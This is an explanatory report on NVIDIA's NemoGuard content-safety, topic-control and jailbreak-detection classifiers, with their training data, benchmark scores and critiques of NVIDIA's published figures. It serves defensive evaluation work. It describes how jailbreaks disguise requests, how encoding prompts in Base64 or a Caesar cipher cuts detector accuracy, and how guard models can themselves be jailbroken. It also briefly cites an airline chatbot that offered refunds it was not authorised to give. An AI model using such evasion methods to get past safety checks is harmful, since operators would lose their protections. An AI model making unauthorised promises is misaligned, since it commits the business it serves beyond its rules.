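# NVIDIA's NemoGuard microservices for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection

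## What NVIDIA released in January 2025

NemoGuard is a set of three classifiers that the chip maker NVIDIA released in January 2025 for companies running applications on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One classifier flags messages with harmful content, another flags messages outside the subjects an operator allows, and the third flags jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training or its operator's rules. NVIDIA ships each classifier with its serving software in a package it calls a NIM microservice. NVIDIA expects developers to connect the classifiers through NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit it introduced in 2023.

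### Why add checks to a model that already has safety training

Developers already give LLMs general training to turn down harmful requests, but an operator (the company that offers the model to its customers) usually has rules of its own. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the NVIDIA paper that introduced the toolkit, calls the rules a model learns in training "embedded" rails. Nobody can easily change these once the model is running, and teaching a model a new one takes a large collection of responses rated by hand. A bank that wants its assistant to stay off politics would have to pay for all that labelling to add one rule. With the toolkit, the bank's developers write the rule outside the model, in a form that people can read and that works with different models.

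Training also fails under attack. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024), the paper behind NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, calls for both safeguards during training and additional tools that block abuse. Even without an attack, a model can be unsuitable for public use. In *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, Etikala (2026) gives the example of a bank's customer-service agent, which may follow its instructions and answer banking questions well without being safe to put in front of users.

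Rebedea and colleagues tested how much outside checks add to a model's own defences, using gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. They took the prompts with the highest harm scores from a public collection of attacks on chatbots and mixed in an equal number of helpful requests. The model alone stopped 93% of the harmful prompts. Adding one check on the input and another on the output raised this to nearly 99%, but also blocked 2% of the helpful requests. The gain may not be the same size on a current system, because the model is long out of date and prompts with top harm scores are presumably easier to spot than borderline ones. Rebedea and colleagues advise against using the toolkit alone where safety is at stake, and recommend relying on the model's training as well.

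People use "guardrail" loosely. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, defines guardrails as programmable rules between users and the model, and includes the standing instructions that an operator puts in the model's prompt. This report uses "guardrail", or "rail", more narrowly to mean a check outside the model that can block or change a message going in or coming out. Standing instructions don't qualify, because they rely on the obedience of the same model that a jailbreak is meant to subvert.

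### Guard models, NIM microservices and NeMo Guardrails

The 2023 version of the toolkit checked a user's message by pasting it into a short prompt that asked a general-purpose LLM whether the message would make a language model break moderation policies. The LLM answered yes or no. This works with any capable model, but it requires a call to a large, expensive system for a one-word answer. Rebedea and colleagues already hoped to supplement such prompts with customised models.

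A guard model is a customised model of this kind: developers train it to classify messages for a guardrail, and it doesn't converse. NVIDIA made two of the three NemoGuard classifiers by adapting Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The method was LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves them alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

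*W* + (α/*r*)·*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin tables that start out small in size and stay that way, *r* (the rank) is how thin they are, and α is a scaling constant. A typical table in Llama 3.1 8B measures 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which NVIDIA used for the content safety model, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that. One practical result is that a developer who already has Meta's model can download NVIDIA's addition separately and attach it.

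The "NIM" in the name refers to how the services are packaged. NVIDIA's *General FAQ* describes a NIM as a Docker container, a sealed bundle of software that runs the same way on different machines. The container holds a model, an inference engine (the program that runs the model efficiently on NVIDIA's processors) and a standard interface. An application sends the container a message over the network and gets a verdict back. This works the same way whatever kind of model produces the verdict, and the three services use quite different kinds.

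None of these containers decides what happens next. That job belongs to NeMo Guardrails, which sits between the application and the main model and works from a configuration that the developer writes. The configuration lists which checks to run, in what order, and what to do when one of them fails. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* distinguishes five places where a check can go:

- on the user's message, before the main model receives it (input rails);
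- on documents that the application looks up (retrieval rails);
- on the course of the conversation (dialog rails);
- on the use of tools, such as a query to an order database (execution rails);
- on the finished reply (output rails).

Input and output rails are the most common, and they are where the NemoGuard classifiers go.

### The path of one message

NVIDIA's tutorial for the release sets up a customer service assistant of the kind an online shop might use, with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the main model. If a customer wrote, "I'd like to return the headphones I bought last week," the assistant would process the message roughly as follows.

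1. The shop's application hands the message to NeMo Guardrails. The main model has not received anything yet.
2. The content safety model gets the message together with a list of unsafe categories, such as violence, harassment and fraud. It returns a rating of "safe".
3. The topic control model gets the shop's own rules and the conversation so far. Returns are the shop's business, so it answers "on-topic".
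4. The jailbreak detector gets the message and returns "false", with a score.
5. The assistant looks up the return policy and the customer's order, and the main model drafts a reply. If the developer has set up retrieval or execution rails, they run at this stage.
6. The content safety model runs again, this time on the customer's message and the draft reply together. If it rates both as safe, the customer gets the reply.

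If a message fails any input check, the main model never receives it and the customer gets a fixed refusal. In the tutorial's jailbreak example, the refusal is "I'm sorry, I can't respond to this." NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* also describes rails that alter a message and let it continue. A rail that masks a credit card number would do this.

The topic check is the one most likely to surprise a customer. The tutorial's sample rules forbid advice on future purchases and any information about other companies' products, so topic control should flag a message asking which headphones to buy instead, even though it is harmless and not a jailbreak attempt. The tutorial runs this check only on user messages. That fits the model, because NVIDIA's technical description, *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, specifies a conversation that ends with a user message, and the verdict concerns that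 message alone. If the main model gives an off-topic reply to an acceptable question, nothing in this configuration checks the reply for relevance.

### The announcement and NVIDIA's reasons

NVIDIA announced the NemoGuard microservices on 16 January 2025. It designed them for AI agents, which are applications where an LLM acts on someone's behalf as well as answering questions. The assistant in the tutorial, for example, can check whether a purchase is still within its return window and update the return. NVIDIA mainly had customer service in mind, and named the automotive, finance, healthcare, manufacturing and retail industries. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases microservices to safeguard AI agents* (2025) explained that chatbots are more likely to drift off topic as a conversation gets longer, so a company's branded assistant may end up chatting about rock stars or a competitor's products.

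| Service | Base model | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adapted with LoRA | A list of unsafe categories and the user's message, with the assistant's reply if there is one | "Safe" or "unsafe" for each message, and the categories violated |
| Topic control | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adapted with LoRA | The operator's rules and the conversation up to the user's latest message | "On-topic" or "off-topic" |
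| Jailbreak detection | Random forest, with a separate embedding model | One user prompt | True or false, and a score |

The content safety and topic control services are Llama models, but NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* lists the jailbreak detector as a random forest, a much older and much smaller kind of classifier that combines the results of many simple decision trees. The forest can't process text, so a separate model first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning, and the forest classifies that list. The launch tutorial told developers to build the jailbreak container themselves. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* (2025), the catalogue page for the ready-made container, gives 14 August 2025 as the container's release date in the catalogue.

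(The names have since moved on. NVIDIA now calls the content safety model Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, and anyone searching for the NemoGuard models will find some of them under the Nemotron brand.)

NVIDIA released three models instead of one, arguing that a single general policy leaves gaps in a complex agent and that several small specialised models can cover them. The headphones example supports this, since recommending a rival's product is harmless and a general policy on harm would not stop a shop's assistant from doing it. Agents also add more places where something can go wrong. VentureBeat's *Nvidia boosts agentic AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* reports that at the press briefing, NVIDIA vice president Kari Briski described a retail service where one customer's question may involve a reasoning model, an agent that retrieves documents and a customer-service assistant, and said,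 "You have to guardrail each one of them."

But this argument supports having several policies, not necessarily a separate model for each. An LLM that takes its rules as text can apply different rules to different messages. NVIDIA's later work moves partly in that direction. *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2026) presents a content safety model, half the size of the Llama pair, that developers can also train to keep a customer-service bot on topic. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (June 2026) adds support for an operator's custom policies to the company's general moderation model. The case for a separate jailbreak detector looks stronger because it rests on a different technique, not just different rules.

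NVIDIA also argued that smaller models would make the checks faster. Briski said companies that had tried guardrails before tended to use larger LLMs for the checking, which kept customers waiting. It is hard to dispute that an eight-billion-weight model returning a word or a short label is faster than a seventy-billion-weight model writing a paragraph, because it does far less computation. VentureBeat reported NVIDIA's figures as 50% better protection for about half a second of added delay. NVIDIA's product page attributes those figures to as many as five guardrails running in parallel, so they don't show how much any one of the three services contributes. NVIDIA also gives the improvement in policy compliance as 1.4 times in one place and 1.5 times in another. If an agent passes a question through three models in turn, with a full set of checks around each, the added delay grows to about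 a second and a half.

### How to read the error rates

Every classifier flags some harmless messages and misses some bad ones. For example, a guard model might check 1,000 messages, 100 of which should be flagged.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 messages that deserved a flag | 90 | 10 |
| 900 harmless messages | 45 | 855 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that the model wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of bad messages that it misses, 10 out of 100, or 10%. *Precision* starts from the flags instead: of the 135 messages flagged, 90 deserved it, which is 67%. The *F1 score* combines precision with the share of bad messages caught (90% here), using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either of the two is low:

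F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.90 / (0.67 + 0.90) ≈ 0.77

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0.

Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful messages are. In the 2023 experiment on gpt-3.5-turbo, the system blocked 99% of harmful prompts and 2% of helpful ones, which gives a false negative rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 2%. Half of the test prompts were harmful, so precision was about 98%. Few of a shop's customers send harmful messages. If 100 out of 10,000 messages were harmful and the two rates held, the system would block 99 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the blocked messages would then be harmless, and precision would drop to 33%.

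False alarms also accumulate when an exchange must pass several checks. The tutorial's configuration has four, three on the customer's question and one on the reply. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless exchanges and their errors were independent, about 7.8% of harmless exchanges would be refused (1 − 0.98⁴). The figure would stay at 2% if all four checks wrongly flagged the same exchanges.

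## Screening for harmful and off-topic messages

NVIDIA wrote the content safety model's rules, since most companies want to block roughly the same harms. For topic control, the operator, such as a bank or a shop, writes the rules because only it knows what its assistant is for.

### What the content safety model reads and returns

The application wraps each exchange in a fixed prompt before the content safety model gets it. In condensed form, the prompt for a harmless exchange might look like this:

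```
TASK: Rate the user's message and the assistant's reply under the policy below.
POLICY: S1 Violence, S2 Sexual, ... S22 Illegal Activity, S23 Immoral/Unethical
CONVERSATION: [a question about how to kill a program that has frozen a laptop,
and a reply explaining how to force it to quit]
ANSWER: JSON only
```

The correct answer is short:

```
{"User Safety": "safe", "Response Safety": "safe"}
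```

JSON is a text format with labelled fields, so software can act on the answer directly. If either message is unsafe, the model adds a third field listing the violated categories, which the application can use to tell the user why it blocked a request.

The two separate ratings matter most when the assistant refuses, because a single rating for the whole exchange wouldn't show an operator whether the assistant had refused or complied. In an example from NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), the technical description of a later version, a user asks in Hindi for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence and the assistant declines. The model rates the request unsafe and the reply safe, and names the weapons category.

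*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model, describes the 23 categories, which the team compiled in two stages. They started with twelve core harms: violence, threats, harassment, hate, profanity, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, self-harm, illegal weapons, controlled substances, criminal planning and breaches of privacy. People labelling the data could also choose "Other" and describe a harm in their own words. The team sorted those descriptions into nine narrower categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation, copyright and unauthorized advice. The remaining two categories are "Other" and "Needs Caution".

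"Needs Caution" is for messages that are ambiguous or lack context, and it was the majority label for 3,840 samples, about 13% of the human-labelled ones. The category lets developers decide during training whether to treat such messages as safe or unsafe, since a games company might tolerate dark humour that a bank would not. Ghosh and colleagues counted it as safe in every model they trained, although the prompt lists it among the unsafe categories, and left a stricter variant for later. An operator who wants doubtful messages blocked would need to test whether the model does this before relying on it.

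Operators can also add categories without retraining the model, because NVIDIA designed it to accept new ones in the prompt. For example, a company can add "financial advice" and describe what it forbids and allows, and the model can then return that category name in its answer.

### Aegis 2.0, the training data

Aegis 2.0 contains 34,248 samples. About half are prompts alone, and the rest are prompts with a reply. Ghosh and colleagues took the prompts from public collections that include harmful requests and jailbreaks. They generated most of the replies with Mistral 7B v0.1, an early open model that complied with many of the harmful requests. This left the dataset short of refusals, so they used Google's Gemma 2 27B to generate 5,200 of them.

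Twelve annotators in the United States labelled the other 29,048 samples, with about three labels for each, and agreed roughly 74% of the time. With that much disagreement between people, some of what counts as an error by the model will be a matter of opinion. (NVIDIA's announcement in January 2025 advertised over 35,000 human-annotated samples. That is slightly more than the whole dataset and about a fifth more than the part that people labelled.)

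The annotators saved effort by giving each conversation one label, but that label didn't show whether the assistant's reply was itself unsafe. If a user asks how to send a bomb by post and the assistant refuses, for example, the conversation is unsafe but the reply is fine. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had a jury of three language models (Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 27B) label the replies in conversations that the annotators had marked unsafe, and took the majority verdict. They picked this jury because its labels agreed best with those of WildGuard, a rival guard model from the Allen Institute for AI that they couldn't use directly because of its licence.

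The model can hardly judge replies unless it is trained on the jury's labels. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a version on the conversation labels alone, its F1 score on replies fell on two public benchmarks, from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuardTest and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest. They describe the lower scores as chance level. The output check, which is half of what an operator uses the model for, therefore depends heavily on the judgement of other language models.

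### Test results and stated limits

Ghosh and colleagues compared their models with competitors on three public datasets. The best NVIDIA variant was also trained on the dialogues used for the topic control model, in which the rules change from one sample to the next. This variant is probably the closest to the released product, which NVIDIA says was trained on both kinds of prompt.

| Model | OpenAI Moderation, prompts | WildGuardTest, prompts | WildGuardTest, replies | XSTest, replies | Reported average F1 |
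|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, with topic dialogues | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.764 |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no extra training | 0.706 | 0.806 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.738 |

The reported average of 0.764 for Llama Guard 3 8B looks wrong. Its four scores average 0.790, which cuts NVIDIA's lead over it from about five points to under three. WildGuard scored slightly higher than NVIDIA's model, but two of the three datasets resemble WildGuard's training data. NVIDIA's model had a similar advantage on the test portion of Aegis 2.0, where it beat WildGuard by about five points on prompts and three on replies.

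Matching WildGuard was still a useful result for NVIDIA because Aegis 2.0 is about a third the size of WildGuard's training set and is open to commercial users. WildGuard's developers generated most of their 92,000 training samples with GPT-4, whose terms restrict commercial use.

To test new categories, Ghosh and colleagues wrote four that were missing from the training policy. The variant with topic dialogues scored 0.748 on financial advice, 0.890 on legal advice, 0.941 on medical advice and 0.772 on requests for explicit images. It beat the variant without them on all four by two to seven points. But the test prompts were synthetic, and annotators had already labelled examples of "unauthorized advice" in the training data, so three of the four categories weren't very new.

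NVIDIA acknowledges several limits of the model. The training data is mainly English, nearly all the non-refusing replies come from one model, and there are too few examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors. The annotators' and the jury's cultural assumptions may also affect the verdicts. Because the guard model is itself a language model, an attacker can try to jailbreak it, and NVIDIA warns that an adversarial prompt can lead it to rate a hidden harmful request as safe.

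### Topic control

The operator writes the rules for the topic control model, which has no built-in list of forbidden subjects. The rules are in plain language and end with a fixed instruction to answer only "on-topic" or "off-topic". In NVIDIA's example, the rules require a polite tone and forbid talk of travel or tourist destinations. After an exchange of greetings, the user asks which beach in Barcelona is the most popular, and the model returns "off-topic".

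Operators can also assign a role. If the rules describe a banking assistant, the model treats anything outside banking as off-topic by default, and the operator can exclude subjects within banking, such as cryptocurrency. The rules may also cover the order and tone of a conversation.

In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) used language models to build the training dialogues. They generated 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, including health, insurance and computer troubleshooting, and wrote detailed rules for each scenario. Two conversations per scenario gave 1,080 dialogues that followed the rules. They then had a model write "distractors", user messages that pull the conversation off course, and choose where to insert them. For the commercial product, NVIDIA used dialogues from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, because OpenAI's terms didn't allow it to use the GPT-4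 version.

Generated distractors tend to be easy to spot. If an assistant has just confirmed a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is an obvious change of subject, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step. To get more distractors like the beach question, Sreedhar and colleagues asked two experts to write 100 distractors for 20 banking dialogues. GPT-4 Turbo detected 74% of the distractors generated by GPT-4 but only 53% of those written by the experts.

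NVIDIA names F1 and accuracy as its metrics for the released model but gives no figures, and its page for the hosted version has none either. The F1 of 0.993 in the paper is for an in-house model with 43 billion weights, tested on synthetic distractors. The most similar model with a score is an adapted Llama 3 8B, which caught 81% of the human-written distractors and wrongly rejected about 0.5% of the on-topic messages, for an F1 of 0.885. The test had only 100 distractors, so the margin of error on the 81% is about eight points either way.

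Even this is a rough guide to the product, which uses Llama 3.1 and a smaller LoRA addition. Sreedhar and colleagues also scored the relative by whether its replies declined to engage, while the product returns a label. (It is unclear whether banking was new to the released model. NVIDIA describes it as absent from the training data, but also lists it among the nine domains the model trained on.)

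### Where each model fits

A bank could need both models because questions that look alike can require different checks. "Which cryptocurrency should I buy?" is harmless, so only topic control would stop it. "How do I open an account in my late uncle's name?" is about bank accounts and might pass the topic check, but the content safety model could flag it under its fraud category.

Topic control is most likely to fail when the subject changes gradually, and Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all models became easier to distract as conversations grew longer. NVIDIA recommends thorough testing outside the nine training domains. An online shop's return desk doesn't clearly fall within any of them, although retail was one of the industries NVIDIA had in mind at launch.

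Neither the content safety model nor the topic control model suits a rule about what the *assistant* may promise. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. Topic control would not catch such an offer because it rates only user messages. The content safety model does check replies, so the obvious workaround is to add "unauthorized refunds" to its categories.

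Hoover and colleagues wrote 543 test conversations around company policies, with rules such as "do not give discounts", and gave the first NemoGuard content model custom definitions where it supported them. The model did poorly, with an F1 of 0.237. Qwen3-8B, a general chat model of about the same size with no guard training, scored 0.607. The policies had a median of ten rules, so a single added category may work better. Still, operators should use custom categories to add harms that resemble the existing ones, and use something else for business rules.

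### Later versions

NVIDIA renamed the first content model Safety Guard V2 and the Aegis 2.0 data the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2. A multilingual successor, v3, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2025 and in NVIDIA's catalogue that October. It keeps the 23 categories and adds Spanish, Mandarin, German, French, Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and Thai to English.

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) produced the new training data from the English set without human labelling. One language model picked out samples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for the target culture, changing names, festivals and food. Google Translate then translated everything. The team translated each sample back into English and kept it only if V2 gave it the same safety label as the original. V2 was also one of the models that labelled the rewritten samples, so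 v3 may have inherited some of V2's mistakes.

Across the multilingual benchmarks, v3 averaged an F1 of 0.842 and V2 averaged 0.642. Most of the gain came from plain translation, and cultural rewriting added only about one point. On prompts in NVIDIA's own nine-language test, V2 (0.639) did worse than the untuned Llama 3.1 8B it was built from (0.776), so training on English data seems to have damaged an ability the base model had. V2 is a poor choice for an assistant with customers in several languages. The case for v3 is less clear for English alone, and NVIDIA doesn't list the topic dialogues among v3's training data, so V2's results on new categories may not carry over to v3.

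According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which used Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B as a baseline, NVIDIA built the model from Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained it on the content safety data and the topic dialogues, with step-by-step reasoning from a larger model. This model and the newer Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety accept an operator's own policies, so they are better candidates than V2 for enforcing business rules.

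NVIDIA has not replaced the topic control model in this way. In June 2026 it still offered the model as a trial service under the NemoGuard name and had last updated its page in March 2025.

### Outside tests

Outside researchers have tested the content models several times, and the results depend on the version used. Hoover and colleagues also ran the first version on six ordinary safety benchmarks, where it averaged 0.723, about the same as Llama Guard 3 (0.721) and well below WildGuard (0.800). On WildGuardTest replies, their scores for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 were within about a point of those NVIDIA had published, but NVIDIA's own model scored 0.645, compared with 0.775 in NVIDIA's paper. A different prompt or way of reading the JSON could explain the gap, but an operator shouldn't rely on the published figure without checking it.

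V2 also ranked below newer competitors in *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a comparison by the developers of a rival model. Their model won 54.1% of its comparisons with other models across a set of guard benchmarks. It ranked above V2 but below Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B (58.2%) and OpenAI's 20-billion-weight guard model (64.0%).

The most detailed outside results for v3 come from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026). *TRACE* tested 18 guard models on English and Chinese prompts, on final replies, and on the reasoning that newer models write out before they reply. That reasoning can contain dangerous detail even when the reply is a refusal. Most of the correct labels came from a majority vote of three large language models.

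| What the guard model judged | v3, F1 | v3's rank among 18 | Best F1 | Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.860 | 8th | 0.912 | 0.731 |
| Reasoning | 0.777 | 5th | 0.843 | 0.631 |
| Final replies | 0.808 | 9th | 0.861 | 0.660 |

That puts v3 in the middle of the models compared and far ahead of Meta's model of the same size. Most of its errors were harmful messages it failed to flag, and its false negative rate was considerably higher than its false positive rate. This makes it suitable for a shop that worries about turning customers away, but less suitable for a service used by teenagers.

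The v3 model was much worse at naming the harm. On the nine risk categories that Wu and colleagues used, it scored an F1 of only 0.271, while OpenAI's guard model reached 0.623. An application that tells users why a message was blocked could often give the wrong reason. Ghosh and colleagues had reported up to 94% accuracy on categories for the first model, after grouping those that overlap.

Public benchmark scores may also overstate how well guard models in general perform. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that all ten models tested, including v3, did worse on newly written prompts. Disguised prompts are even harder for guard models to classify. When Wu and colleagues looked only at prompts encoded with simple schemes such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, v3's F1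 on prompts dropped from 0.860 to 0.286, and none of the other 17 models scored above 0.55.

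## Detecting jailbreak attempts

A content safety model classifies a message by its subject, which a jailbreak can hide in a long story or a set of invented rules. NVIDIA trained its third classifier, the jailbreak detector, to recognise these ways of disguising a request. It should flag a message that tells the assistant to play a character who has no rules, whatever request follows. The content safety model is responsible for direct requests, such as a user asking how to build a weapon.

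Attackers can copy a jailbreak instead of writing one. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Five of them worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 95% of the time, and the oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days. Since people reuse jailbreaks for that long, a classifier trained on known ones could catch many attacks. The study also tested the 2023 NeMo Guardrails toolkit, which lowered the attacks' success rate by only about two percentage points.

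### From prompt to verdict

Snowflake Arctic Embed M Long, an embedding model that Snowflake built for search, produces the forest's 768 input numbers. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Erick Galinkin and Martin Sablotny of NVIDIA observe that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts use much the same words and phrases but have different embeddings.

The best random forest in the paper has 100 decision trees, each up to 20 levels deep. Each level of a tree tests one of the 768 numbers (for example, whether number 212 is above 0.03), and the result determines the next test, until the tree classifies the prompt as "jailbreak" or "not a jailbreak". Each tree is trained on a random sample of the training prompts and a random selection of the numbers, so the trees make different mistakes, and their combined vote is usually better than any single tree's.

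In NVIDIA's sample output, "hello this is a test" gets the label "false" and a score of about −0.99. NVIDIA's model card (its technical description of the model) lists the score as a probability, which can't be negative. The sign seems to show the outcome of the vote, and the size its margin. Developers who want a stricter or looser cut-off should look at the scores on real traffic first.

Long prompts are the reason the choice of embedding model matters. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks average 555 tokens. Two of the four embedding models that Galinkin and Sablotny tried, including one of NVIDIA's own, read at most 512. Snowflake's reads 8,192. (The model card offers that NVIDIA model as another source for the 768 numbers, but according to the paper it produces 1,024, so it would need a forest of its own.)

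### Why a random forest

Galinkin and Sablotny tried four kinds of classifier on the embeddings. The simplest stores the embeddings of known prompts and labels a new prompt by its nearest neighbours. The others were a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. The random forest did best with three of the four embedding models, but only by a small margin. The six best combinations of classifier and embedding model scored between 0.75 and 0.83 on the held-out test.

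Most rival detectors, such as Meta's PromptGuard, are small language models fine-tuned to spot attacks. Galinkin and Sablotny argue that the forest is cheaper to keep up to date. As new jailbreaks appear, NVIDIA can retrain the forest on them without changing the embedding model. NVIDIA's whole download for the forest is 4.82 MB. Galinkin and Sablotny also expected their detector to cost less and respond faster than a general-purpose LLM, but they measured neither.

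They also argue that the method is more accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker. Other developers had trained the rival detectors on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the training data. Datta and Rajasekar (2025) ran a fairer test in *JavelinGuard*, using detectors from their own security company. They built several on the same base model and tested them on ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The versions that ended in a random forest or XGBoost missed about 47% of the jailbreaks. Fully fine-tuned versions missed between 2% and 25%, with slightly more false alarms. They did not test NVIDIA's detector, but their results are evidence against the claim that tree models on top of an embedding are more accurate.

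The cost argument is sound, but operators benefit only if someone retrains the model. NVIDIA's model card lists only version 1.0. The paper's largest training set ends in December 2023, and NVIDIA's catalogue now marks the container "End of Support".

### NVIDIA's three tests

Galinkin and Sablotny published three tests of the Snowflake version in December 2024, the month before the release. PromptGuard was its closest competitor.

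| Test set | NVIDIA: F1 | False positives | False negatives | PromptGuard: F1 | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | 0.9601 | 0.42% | 4.35% | 0.3029 | 50.66% | 4.50% |
| Their own held-out data | 0.8333 | 0.92% | 21.88% | 0.4518 | 19.72% | 12.19% |
| ToxicChat | 0.2833 | 0.24% | 81.32% | 0.5287 | 2.04% | 18.68% |

NVIDIA's detector flagged fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in each of the three tests. PromptGuard flagged half of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub, which would make it unusable on similar traffic.

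The share of jailbreaks that the detector misses is far less stable, and on ToxicChat it missed four out of five. The published rates are consistent with it catching 17 of 91 jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny thought that ToxicChat's labels slightly overcount jailbreaks, but PromptGuard missed fewer than one in five under the same labels. They considered JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three datasets because it contains jailbreaks that people share and use. That is a good reason to consider its attacks realistic, but ToxicChat is probably a better guide to the mix of messages that a public chatbot receives.

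NVIDIA's model card gives only the JailbreakHub result. It puts false positives and false negatives each at "less than 1% of evaluated examples", but those examples include all the prompts in the test, most of which were harmless. The detector missed 4.35% of the jailbreaks. NVIDIA's documentation calls the detector the best-known public model for the task, although PromptGuard beat it on one of the three tests in NVIDIA's paper.

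### Possible overlap between training and test data

The detector missed 22% of the jailbreaks in data held out from its own training collections but only 4% of those in JailbreakHub. This is odd because detectors usually do worse on data from sources they weren't trained on.

Galinkin and Sablotny credit both JailbreakHub and their largest training set, which they call DAN, to Shen and colleagues. The counts they give for DAN, 1,405 and 15,140, match the number of jailbreaks and the total number of prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection. The training and test prompts therefore share a source, but whether they are the same prompts is not documented. Galinkin and Sablotny removed duplicates within the training data but do not mention removing duplicates between that data and JailbreakHub.

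The published error rates are consistent with a JailbreakHub test in which the detector missed 29 of 666 jailbreaks and flagged 24 of 5,721 harmless prompts. These prompts make up less than half of the full collection. They may come from an earlier version, since Shen and colleagues' paper dates from August 2023 but now covers prompts up to December 2023.

Galinkin and Sablotny trained on 80% of their data. If that data included all the JailbreakHub jailbreaks, and the detector trained on 80% of them, got those right and missed 21.88% of the rest, it would have missed roughly 4.4% overall, close to the reported 4.35%. This could be a coincidence, and the same calculation for false positives gives 0.18%, not the reported 0.42%. But an outside test also suggests overlap. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the detector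 on the 1,405 DAN jailbreaks, which the paper lists as training data, and it missed 3.56%. Its performance on JailbreakHub looks much more like its performance on training data than on held-out data.

The model card lists AdvBench, Wildjailbreak and a small collection by a user called jackhhao as training sets. Only the last is also in the paper, yet the card repeats the paper's exact JailbreakHub scores. The card's entry for Wildjailbreak gives 5,721 benign prompts and 666 jailbreaks, the same counts that fit the JailbreakHub test. NVIDIA may have trained the released model on its test data, or someone may have copied the counts into the wrong entry, but the company's published documents don't show which.

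(The paper also counts all 15,140 DAN prompts as harmless, though in Shen and colleagues' data that total includes the jailbreaks. If the training data had the same error, some jailbreaks carried a "harmless" label. The copy that Datta and Rajasekar used has 14,375 harmless prompts, which is what correct labels would give, so the mistake may be confined to the paper's table.)

For an operator planning for unfamiliar jailbreaks, the detector's 78% detection rate on the held-out data is a better starting point than the 96% on the model card. None of this proves that the JailbreakHub score is inflated.

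### Outside tests

Abouzaid and colleagues also ran the detector on AdvBench, where it flagged 86% of 520 attacks. If the model card is right, those attacks were also in the training data. The detector flagged only 21% of a set of prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override an application's own, but NVIDIA did not build it to detect those. The 21% should be treated with some caution because it comes from a table that contradicts the paper's commentary, which describes the detector as having high recall on this set. Attackers can also adapt to evade such detectors. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) analyzed evasion attacks on them, including attacks on NVIDIA's.

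Nobody seems to have published the detector's false positive rate on a company's everyday traffic. Even a low rate there might not hold inside an agent, which also reads the output of its tools. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a prompt-injection detector, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% and 67% of harmless tool outputs in two agent benchmarks. NVIDIA designed its detector for user prompts, so a developer running it on tool outputs should measure false positives there separately.

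NVIDIA validated the detector on English prompts and warns that it may perform differently on other inputs. Tests in other languages seem to be missing. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) cites earlier research which found that translated malicious prompts succeed more often against advanced LLMs, so attackers have a reason to try other languages. A shop with Spanish-speaking customers would have to test the detector on Spanish prompts itself.

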